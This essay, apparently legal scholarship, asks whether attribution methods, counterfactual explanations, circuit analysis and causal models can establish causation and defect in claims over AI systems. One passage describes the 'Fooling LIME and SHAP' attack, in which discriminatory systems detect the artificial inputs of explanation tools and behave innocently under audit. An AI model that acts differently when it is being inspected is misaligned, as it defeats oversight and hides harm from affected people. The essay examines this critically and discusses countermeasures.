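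Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work, and 21 said they had often seen such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, and most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of those words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and SHAP was about 0.9, but the correlation between two of the gradient methods was almost zero. They also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

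Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a plain gradient and a Shapley value, for example, measure different things. But two honest experts could then rank the same patient's facts in different orders, and a judge would have no established way to choose between them. Agreement is not entirely reassuring either, because a developer could produce it deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a network so that explanation methods agree about it.

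LIME may explain the same output differently from one run to the next, because its explanation depends on which altered copies of the input the program randomly draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

Besides choosing a favourable method, a dishonest developer can build a system that misleads LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones, so the system can be designed to behave differently when it detects them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) disguised systems that decided purely by race or gender, built with data on criminal defendants, local communities and loan applicants. In the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked an irrelevant input first in every test case about defendants and communities. SHAP was harder to fool but still usually failed to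 rank race or gender first.

Researchers have proposed countermeasures, including *SHLIME* (2025). A court's expert could also test the system on real records, since the disguised systems mostly kept discriminating on those. The expert would have to choose the records carefully, because changing one fact in a real record can create a combination that looks artificial.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the problem goes well beyond deliberate fraud. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company and doctors improving a diagnostic tool together, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. In an adversarial setting, the party giving the explanation can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. Each choice may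 be defensible, but together they give that party considerable freedom to produce an explanation that suits it.

In one experiment, two models of diabetes data agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data moved almost all the credit from one input to the other. For a model of breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations looked much the same whether researchers trained the model properly or on random labels.

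A hospital and a developer may cooperate while installing a triage system, but they and the patient become adversaries once the patient sues. Bordt and colleagues' argument applies most directly to an explanation the defendant supplies. A claimant's expert with access to the network can choose a different baseline, and cross-examination can expose both sides' choices. Bordt and colleagues would reply that an examiner with that much access should ignore the explanation and test the network directly.

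### When a local explanation is informative

The criticisms left open whether a better method might eventually fix the problem. Günther and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the task itself, because an explanation of one decision can't reveal much about an arbitrarily complex system. Their theorems apply even when the provider is honest and calculates everything exactly.

On one definition, an explanation is informative if it rules out some way the system might behave in other cases that the output alone does not rule out. Whether it does depends on what the recipient already knows about the system. If the recipient knows that the output follows a straight line, the slope at one point determines the whole line. If the line may have tiny wiggles, the slope at one point could be almost anything, so it doesn't show the line's general direction.

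Günther and colleagues prove similar results for more realistic systems:

- Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but become informative if there is a known limit on how steep the slope is and how quickly it can change.
- SHAP is uninformative for decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, if the trees can be of any depth. It becomes informative if there is a known limit on the depth.
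- Any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one, if the system can be arbitrarily complex.

Günther and colleagues count only what an explanation rules out with certainty, which is a much stricter standard than the balance of probabilities, and they leave arguments from probability to future work. If developers' networks usually behave smoothly, an attribution could still make one account of a network more probable than another. But SHAP did little better than guessing on the ordinary trained networks that Bilodeau and colleagues used, so a claimant can't just assume that the network behaves smoothly. An expert who relies on an attribution should also present evidence that the network is stable around this patient, such as its outputs on many similar records.

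Another objection, from Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), is that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. If a hospital or a patient proved the attribution wrong, that would not show whether the network was right to mark the patient "not urgent".

### What an attribution can support

Even the critics accept that attributions have uses. Günther and colleagues describe them as a useful heuristic for exploring data and finding bugs, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can identify some of the factors behind a decision.

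*A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes a model that sorted messages into "Christian" and "Atheism" and was right 92.4% of the time on test data. The accuracy figure alone did not show that the model depended on a quirk of that collection of messages and would not be able to tell such texts apart in the real world. LIME revealed this by removing words to see how the prediction changed.

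Such findings are more useful to claimants than to defendants. Fresz and colleagues, writing about European product liability, conclude that local explanations can help to find defects but can't establish that a product has none. An explanation doesn't have to be complete or even consistent to help find a defect, because an expert can run the method several times and investigate whatever it turns up. A developer who reports that SHAP gave race or age an attribution of zero has done little to show that the product has no defect.

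Testing the network directly matters more than the attribution that prompted the test, because once the expert has the test result, the court no longer needs the attribution. Suppose an attribution suggests that a network diagnosed disease from a watermark on an X-ray. The expert can remove the watermark, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a test needs. For ten pixels of a watermark, and a network whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence on those pixels more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

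If a direct test confirms an attribution, the attribution can help show that the output depended on a particular input. In a product liability claim, that dependence is evidence of a defect if a safe system would not have used the input in that way. In negligence, the claimant would also need evidence that a careful developer would have found the problem. An untested attribution is mainly a reason to investigate further, even if a court would admit it.

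In the triage example, if age and manner of arrival each had a share of 1/2, the expert would have good reason to run the network on the records of other young walk-in patients. The network would mark them all "not urgent", which would be strong evidence of a defect. But the shares are not evidence that the gap in the training data produced the rule, because they would be the same if better data had also led to that rule.

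## Does a counterfactual explanation answer the but-for question?

A counterfactual explanation looks more useful to a court than an attribution because, like the but-for question, it concerns what would have happened if something had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

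### Searching for the nearest alternative

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Wachter and colleagues turn this round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input until the output changes. The program looks for the altered input x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the real input, and d(x, x′) is the distance between it and the altered one.
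- f(x′) is the network's output for the altered input, and y′ is the output that the person wanted. The squared term is zero when the two match.
- λ sets how much a mismatch counts. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k), where k runs over the inputs. MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation of input k, roughly how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people vary widely on that input. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

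The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. In one experiment, a small network predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and a program searched for changes that would give a student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared differences and no rescaling, the student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With the formula above, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

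In the triage example, the network marks only one of the three other possible patients urgent. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that the network would have marked this patient urgent if the patient had been 40 or over and had not walked in. A but-for test on single inputs identifies no cause here, but the explanation identifies the two inputs together. A court that knows this is the nearest alternative can also infer that neither change alone would have been enough, and so work out the network's whole rule. It would learn much less from an explanation of a network with hundreds of inputs, where the search may also miss the nearest alternative.

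### Nearest is not the same as lawful

Both facts in the pair are still about the patient, and neither is a breach of duty. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who study causes and those who explain models share the basic idea of a counterfactual but use and interpret it differently. Lawyers use it in a third way, in which the alternative has to come from lawful conduct.

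Suppose the network also reads blood pressure and marks a patient urgent if the upper figure is below 90. A nurse carelessly enters 120 when the true figure is 95. According to the explanation, the network would have marked the patient urgent at 89. This is true, but the nurse's mistake made no difference, because the network would not have marked the patient urgent at 95 either. If the true figure had been 70, the mistake would have made a difference. The explanation would be the same in both cases, because the search starts from the recorded 120 and does not use the figure a careful nurse would have entered.

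The nearest alternative may not be possible. Wachter and colleagues accept that it should come from a "possible world", but their first searches on the student data did not meet this requirement. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, and the program returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 until they restricted it to those two values. Photographs are harder, because a change too small for a person to see can change a network's answer.

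A set of possible values can also describe an unlikely history. A patient who comes by ambulance usually arrives with a paramedic's notes and some early measurements. If the program changes only how the patient arrived, it describes an ambulance patient with no paramedic records.

The explanation also covers only the mark, and when there are more than two levels of urgency, somebody has to choose which other mark to ask about. The nearest alternative might move the patient up one level out of five and still leave too long a wait. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the same problem with loans, where an explanation of how to get a high-interest loan may not help someone who wants a low rate.

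### Hidden assumptions and rival answers

Barocas and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind also assume that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that the training data are enough to put different features on one scale, that nothing else in the person's life matters, and that the model is stable and responds in a consistent direction. Not all of these assumptions matter to a court, because Barocas and colleagues were writing about people who want advice, and an injured patient doesn't need to know how to get a better result next time.

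The scale matters because two lenders with identical rules can give the same applicant different explanations. An applicant might qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The extra year is the nearer change if one lender's data make $5,000 equivalent to a year, but the extra income is nearer if another lender's data make $10,000 equivalent to a year.

Moving an input further in the same direction can also reverse a model's answer. For example, a model might approve people who have spent two to four years in their job and reject those who have spent five or more. So if a network changes its answer at a blood pressure of 89, a court can't know whether it would give the same new answer at 70 unless someone runs it at 70.

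Several alternatives can also be equally near. If the triage rule were "not urgent if T=1 and Y=1", changing either fact would produce an urgent mark. The hospital could truthfully report that the manner of arrival made the difference and not mention age. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even a single method can return several explanations for the same model and input. There is also no agreed way to choose between them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that many measures of quality conflict and that the only clear guideline is to check that the output changes.

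Having several counterfactuals for one decision should not be much of a problem for a court, because an injury can have many but-for causes and two true counterfactuals don't contradict each other. But a party could mislead the court by leaving some out. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues add that searching for easy changes may hide the role of characteristics that nobody can change.

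*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sensibly concludes that a person contesting a decision may need an alternative other than the one nearest to the real input. An alternative is relevant if it changes a feature that the decision maker was not allowed to use and the decision depends robustly on that feature. A negligence claimant can similarly argue that the relevant alternative is the one that careful conduct would have produced, however far it is from the real input.

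### Do these explanations identify causes?

On the philosopher James Woodward's account, one variable directly causes another if some possible change to the first would change the second while all other variables stay fixed. In the triage example, neither T nor Y passes this test alone. But an expert can treat the two as one combined variable, and changing that variable changes the mark, so walking in and being under 40 are parts of a single cause. Every valid counterfactual explanation describes a change to one or more inputs that would change the output, so it always identifies at least one cause in this sense.

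For groups of features, the definition could include irrelevant ones. Changing T, Y and the patient's postcode together would also change the mark, even if the network ignores postcodes. The NESS test excludes the postcode because it is not a necessary member of the set. A search for the nearest alternative normally excludes it too, since an unnecessary change adds distance.

A counterfactual explanation may not list every cause. It omits any cause that would alter the output only after a larger change than the one it reports, and a dishonest bank could define distance, the measure of a change's size, so that a change of race always counted as the largest. An expert could test every group of inputs instead, but 20 inputs form more than a million groups, and each input may have several values to test.

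*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation also needs a causal equation that supports the counterfactuals, which in the triage example would be the rule itself. That seems right for scientific understanding, but a court deciding factual causation can compare two outcomes without knowing the general rule, provided it has reliable evidence of what the second outcome would have been. The rule would matter more in proving a defect, because that depends on how the network treats other patients.

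I expect a court would accept that a network's inputs cause its outputs, even though some philosophers doubt this because a network is a mathematical object. The hospital's computer is a physical machine, and what a nurse types into it affects what appears on the screen.

### Causal recourse

Ordinary counterfactual explanations change one or more features and hold all the others fixed. Causal recourse, a method for advising people how to get a better decision, lets other features change as a result. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The lender requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. An ordinary explanation would be that a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000 would meet the requirement.

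In the example, though, people save 30% of their salary, so a higher salary also increases savings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of savings came from elsewhere.
2. Raise the salary to $85,000, and leave the saving habit and the $2,500 as they are.
3. Recalculate. Savings become $28,000, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

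A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 given in the ordinary explanation. Advice that ignores the consequences of a change can also be useless. For example, a farming team might move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there, but the colder air cancels the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual explanation generally guarantees the predicted result only if the changed features don't affect any others.

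This is much closer to a court's reasoning, and the same calculation works for past events if the equations have stayed the same. The equations are hard to get, however. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a full causal model is often unavailable and that nobody can guarantee recourse without one, although a method based only on which variables affect which can make success probable. Civil courts decide on probabilities, so this limit matters less to a claimant than to a borrower who wants a guarantee. But causal recourse still holds the lender's model fixed, so it can't show what better training data would have done.

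### Questioning the system about an incident

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, have an investigator choose the alternative, much as a court would, instead of searching for the nearest one. A tool called soid then works out what the system would have decided under that alternative. They compare the process to cross-examination.

In their example, a self-driving car approaches a junction where another car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The self-driving car moves forward, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The investigator has the self-driving car's code and logs, and proceeds like this:

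1. Find the moment when the car decided to move, and list what it had perceived, such as the other car's position and signal.
2. Change one of these facts, or allow it to take several values.
3. Specify a behaviour, such as staying still.
4. Ask whether the car *might* have behaved that way in at least one of the alternatives, or whether it *would* have done so in all of them.

The tool runs the code with symbols in place of the changed values and produces a logical formula that covers every path the program could take. A solver, a program that checks such formulas, then proves the answer. If the answer to a "might" question is yes, the investigator also receives a specific situation in which the car behaves that way. If the answer to a "would" question is no, the investigator receives a counterexample.

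Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car in a simulator. All three entered the junction, but the questions told them apart:

| Car | What training rewarded | Might it have waited if the signal had been different? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashing | Yes | No |
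| Impatient | Speed only | No | No |
| Pathological | Mainly crashing | No | Yes, which would lure the other car into its path |

An explanation in words might not have distinguished the standard car from the pathological one, since the same sentence about making progress would have fitted both. Most queries took less than 20 seconds, but allowing the other car's position to vary over a range increased the time to between two and five minutes.

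The proof holds only if the code and logs are the ones from the real incident and the code always gives the same output for the same input. The tool does not model the traffic, so it can prove what the car would have decided but not whether the collision would have happened. Judson and colleagues also left deep neural networks to future work. An expert can still run such a network on one specified alternative, but that doesn't prove how it would behave across a whole range of alternatives.

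A "would" proof is much stronger than the balance of probabilities requires, while a "might" answer can fall short of it. The standard car would have waited if it had seen at least one other signal. But in a claim against the other driver for a misleading signal, the court would need to know whether the car would have waited if it had seen the signal a careful driver would have given.

### When the input is the right thing to change

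In that claim, the driver's breach reached the self-driving car as an input. Careful driving would have changed the input but not the car's code. A counterfactual about the input is therefore the same as the but-for question, at least for the car's decision. The same is true when a nurse enters the wrong blood pressure or a sensor fails because someone neglected to maintain it.

Judson and colleagues' other example is a program that predicts health risk from height and weight, designed for metres and kilograms but given inches and pounds. Someone who is 70 inches tall and weighs 250 pounds has a body mass index of about 36, but the program would calculate about 0.05. In their test, it wrongly classified a person as low risk. The decision rule was correct, so explaining the rule alone would not have revealed the mistake. The tool found in about four seconds that a different weight could have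 produced a high-risk result. The legal question is slightly different. It is what the program would have done with the same person's measurements in the right units, and a single run can answer it.

Treating the inputs as independent also makes more sense in these cases, because a typing error in one box doesn't change the others, whereas a real change in a patient's condition often would. Wachter and colleagues suggest using counterfactual explanations to look for errors in the data.

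Suppose a garage carelessly left a car's radar disconnected, and the car failed to brake for a pedestrian. To find out whether it would have braked with a working radar, an expert would reconstruct the missing readings from the other sensors and from measurements at the scene, then run the same software on them. The exact readings will be uncertain, but that doesn't matter if the car would have braked for every plausible reading. If it would have braked for only 80% of them, and they are about equally likely, the claimant has still shown that it probably would have braked.

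The court would then have to consider whether the collision would still have happened. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If the radar could have detected the pedestrian only 10 metres ahead, the car would still have hit the pedestrian, at about 26 km/h. The claimant would need medical evidence of how much less serious the injuries would have been at that speed.

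## Can a causal model of the network or the incident do better?

An expert who uses attributions or counterfactual explanations changes the network's inputs and looks at its outputs. With a causal model, the expert can also change a number inside the network or an event in the hospital.

A record of what happened does not by itself identify causes. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at the board game Go. Researchers can log every weight and intermediate number in the network and still struggle to explain why it chose a particular move.

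### Changing a number inside the network

The numbers that a network calculates on the way from input to output are its activations. Unlike the weights, they can differ from patient to patient. Researchers study them with activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as the basis of most methods for finding the working parts of a network:

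1. Run the network on the real input and store the activations.
2. Run it on a second input that differs in the respect that matters, and store those activations too.
3. Run it on the real input again, but overwrite some of the activations with those from the second run.

If the output changes, the overwritten activations made a difference to it.

Suppose one neuron (a single unit of the network) in the triage example seems to carry the patient's age. Replacing its value with the one it takes for an older patient would not change this patient's mark, because walking in was enough by itself to produce that mark. The but-for test therefore fails inside the network because of the same redundancy that makes it fail on the inputs. The expert would have to try the swap on a patient under 40 who came by ambulance, whose mark should change to urgent.

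The choice of replacement value matters too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose between two possible capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions barely changed the lead. The model needed these neurons, but their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they seemed to carry no information specific to one answer, such as Paris.

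Setting neurons to zero is rather like asking in *Barnett* what would have happened if there had been no hospital. An expert who used only that test could truthfully testify that the neurons affected the answer, but a judge could easily take this to mean that the neurons explained it.

### What causal abstraction claims

Patching shows that some activations matter but not what they mean. Causal abstraction is a stricter framework. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that they claim describes the network's internal calculation, and says which neurons correspond to each of its variables. If the claim is right, then when the researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching change to the neurons, the algorithm and the network should give the same output.

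The usual test replaces a variable's value on one input with its value on another, in both the algorithm and the network. The score is the proportion of these swaps after which the two outputs agree. Méloux, Portet and colleagues note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that researchers usually test only a random sample of swaps because there are too many to try.

A successful abstraction of the triage network would be much more useful in court than its weights. A witness could identify the neurons for "walked in" and "under 40" and explain that either group alone is enough to produce "not urgent". The other side's expert could repeat the swaps. The abstraction would also cover every patient, which matters for proving a defect.

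### Tracing an answer through a language model

Language models are harder to interpret, partly because one neuron may help represent several unrelated things. To make attribution graphs, which are one response to this problem, researchers usually train a more readable substitute for parts of the model, built from "features" that are mostly inactive and tend to correspond to one recognisable thing each. For a single prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses later features and the final answer. It then removes the weak links, leaving a diagram of the route from prompt to answer.

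The graph describes the substitute model, so researchers check it by changing the corresponding activations in the original. The Anthropic researchers who introduced these graphs in 2025 wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. That is a good rate for research, but a claimant has to explain one particular output and can't choose an easier one.

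Yavuz describes an example from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. The language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons it had found in an attribution graph, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

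Yavuz then tested how much of such a group is necessary, using three smaller models and questions that also take two steps. One question requires going from the Eiffel Tower to France, then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, where the correct answer in this example was "France".

| Model | Questions where the model came to prefer the first-step answer | Of those, questions where two separate parts of the group each had this effect |
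|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough. The smallest effective subset ranged from one neuron to eight. The same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions. Copying in activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from the idea of France.

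### Many explanations of one network

Two separate groups of neurons can each be capable of changing the same answer, just as two counterfactuals can both be true. When that happens, it weakens the testimony of a witness who presents one group as *the* reason for the output.

The results of Méloux and colleagues are more awkward because the explanations they found contradict one another. They trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1, then searched for every explanation that met the field's standards. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. When they instead started with two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activations.

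The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so systems that do more than one thing may have fewer interpretations, but the experiments used toy networks.

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five real, though small, language models. The task was to copy a sequence, and the researchers varied how common the words in it were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different but worked almost equally well when the researchers swapped them. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency produced different circuits.

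Two honest experts could therefore bring different diagrams of the same network to court. If the diagrams are interchangeable, as in this experiment, the disagreement is harmless, though a cross-examiner could make it seem to discredit the evidence. If they describe different algorithms, as in Méloux and colleagues' experiment, the court has a problem whenever its decision depends on which is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That seems a reasonable standard for factual cause, which concerns outcomes, but a weaker one for a claim that a network decided for a forbidden reason.

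These tests also cover only a small share of the models in use. The models in the two language-model experiments had at most 1.7 billion weights, and the one in Goodfire's example had 32 billion. The leading commercial models are probably much larger. Their developers do not publish the weights, so an outside expert can't patch them without the developer's cooperation or a court order.

### What counts as a cause of the incident

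In a causal model of the incident, the equations link variables that a judge would recognise, such as the patient's age, the mark, whether a nurse checked it and whether the patient was injured. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed a definition of an actual cause in such a model with Judea Pearl. In the version in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a fact or group of facts X is a cause of an outcome if:

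1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some change to X that would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while certain other variables stayed at the values they really had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If X is a single fact and nothing else has to stay fixed, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition.

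In the triage example, the equation for the mark is max(T, Y), which equals 1, or "not urgent", if either input is 1. Changing either input alone, as in the but-for test, leaves the mark at 1, but changing both makes it 0. The cause is therefore the pair T=1 and Y=1, and each fact is part of a cause. Halpern's example of a forest fire has the same structure, because either the lightning or the arsonist's match would have set the dry forest alight.

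Lawyers who use the NESS test would call each of the two facts a cause. This differs from Halpern's definition mostly in vocabulary, since he notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under his definition. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, which compares his approach with NESS, Halpern (2014) objects that NESS never defines when a set of conditions is "sufficient". In a causal model, the equations determine whether a set of conditions is sufficient.

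The definition also applies to conduct. Suppose again that the developer left out young walk-in patients and the hospital told staff to see every walk-in last. If either breach alone was enough to delay this patient, the two breaches together are the cause of the delay, and each is part of that cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this all-or-nothing concept into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote for the winner becomes decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1.

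For the triage patient, the mark would depend on T if Y were 0, and on Y if T were 0. In each case one other fact has to change first, so k is 1 and each fact has a degree of 1/2.

These degrees are not shares of the damages. Shares can't total more than 100% of the loss, but the degrees of the six voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, or 600%. A low degree shows only that the outcome had other support.

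Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by probability. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which, that one has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0. Each has a blame of 1/10. The calculation can use what a person should have known rather than what they knew, which brings it closer to negligence, but it doesn't determine what the person should have known.

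Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) try to make Shapley values causal in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*. They compare the actual case with cases drawn at random from the population, let each change affect whatever depends on it, and divide the total effect among the variables. If the hospital's patients are an even mix of the four types, walking in and being under 40 each get 1/8, the same as with ordinary SHAP, because neither affects the other. The method differs more from SHAP when one fact affects another.

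Lee and colleagues warn that data almost never determine a full causal model. This is less of a problem for the network itself, because the parties can calculate exactly how its mark depends on the inputs. But nobody has an exact equation for how a busy emergency department would have responded to a different mark.

### Audita

A causal model is only as reliable as the evidence that goes into it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that combines a secure record with an automatic version of these calculations. The system is designed for groups of AI programs, robots and people who give one another instructions.

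Each participant signs its messages with a digital key. Each message cites the earlier messages it acts on and states its intended effect. A recorder periodically seals the messages with a digital fingerprint, so that later changes are detectable. If the triage hospital used such a system, the network's mark would cite the reception record, and the nurse's decision would cite the mark. The record would also show if a nurse who had a duty to check the mark sent no message.

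After an accident, Audita applies a two-step test. The first step removes any message whose effect never reached the outcome, such as when nobody received an order to delay the patient. The second applies Halpern's modified definition to the remaining messages and omissions, and calculates degrees of responsibility. Audita then reruns the incident with each proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set amount. Du and Chen keep causation separate from breach of duty, so Audita can report that someone broke a rule but that this made no difference.

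Du and Chen prove that this test finds the same causes as NESS when incidents are monotone, meaning that an extra harmful event never prevents the harm. The two tests agree because both then depend on the smallest sets of facts that were enough for the outcome. A cause on Halpern's definition is a smallest group that includes at least one fact from every such set. In the triage example the sets are {T} and {Y}, so the group must include both T and Y, which are the two NESS causes. The proof would not cover a hospital where a second wrong mark set off an alarm that brought a doctor.

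Du and Chen compared Audita with Shapley values and with a language model that read the log and named a culprit, in an experiment where several language models worked together on school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility, which was 0.589 for the language model, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.170 for Audita. On simulated robot accidents with structures based on 42 public accident reports, Audita made no errors. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the language model always named a culprit and Audita never did.

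Du and Chen calculated the correct answers in their experiments with the same concept of responsibility that Audita uses, so the results show that Audita calculates this quantity well, but not that a court would agree with the answer. Audita's findings of culpability also depend on the rules that people register in advance. Changing only those rules reversed the finding in 69.8% of cases.

Audita depends on three assumptions:

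- The parties can rerun the system exactly. If they can't, the reruns give only statistical evidence.
- Participants influence one another only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not blame anyone wrongly.
- Nobody has stolen a signing key.

The first assumption matters most for ordinary litigation. Du and Chen also tried a reduced version of their method on 184 old logs that nobody could rerun. It identified the responsible program in 41% of them, no better than language models that read the same logs. So a claimant gains little from the method if the hospital has kept the log but not a working copy of the system.

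Audita also excludes harm that builds up gradually without a threshold, the kind for which the House of Lords developed material contribution in *Bonnington*. It records only what participants do while the system is running, so the triage developer's earlier choice of training data would not be in the record.

### What the logs showed in Tempe

Investigators can establish a great deal with ordinary logs. In March 2018 a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Its reconstruction included this sequence:

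| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian but did not classify her as one |
| Over the next few seconds | It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded her earlier path at each switch |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, but a built-in delay of one second held back its response |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

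The board could trace the failure to people's decisions without knowing why the classifier's weights gave "bicycle" at one moment and "other" at the next. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had added the delay to prevent false alarms. Uber also kept the car's original emergency braking off while its own system was driving.

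The investigation produced something close to but-for evidence. Volvo, which made the car, simulated the crash with the original braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was not a neutral party, and the result is relevant to fault only if a careful company would have left the braking on or provided an equally good substitute. But the simulation reversed the human decision to switch off the braking and traced the effects through to the collision, which no explanation of the classifier's output could have done.

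The board named the operator's failure to watch the road, because of a mobile phone, as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. In Halpern's terms, if either an attentive operator or working brakes would have prevented the death, both failures were but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1. The board's distinction between them was therefore a judgment about importance, which the logs could not determine. It was also not a finding of legal liability. American law keeps the board's reports out of civil damages claims, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports.

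### Who chooses the variables?

The main objection to causal models is that whoever chooses the variables can shape the verdict. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing her gender alone would not have helped, because she would then have failed the credit check. Changing her credit alone would not have helped either, because the bank would not have checked it.

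Halpern's definition gives the sensible answer, that Alice was refused the loan because of her gender, if the model includes the variable "failed a credit check". Alice did not fail one, and the definition allows an expert to hold that fact fixed. Had she then been a man, she would have got the loan. Without that variable, the model contains only the rule "reject if female or bad credit", and the cause is her gender and her bad credit together.

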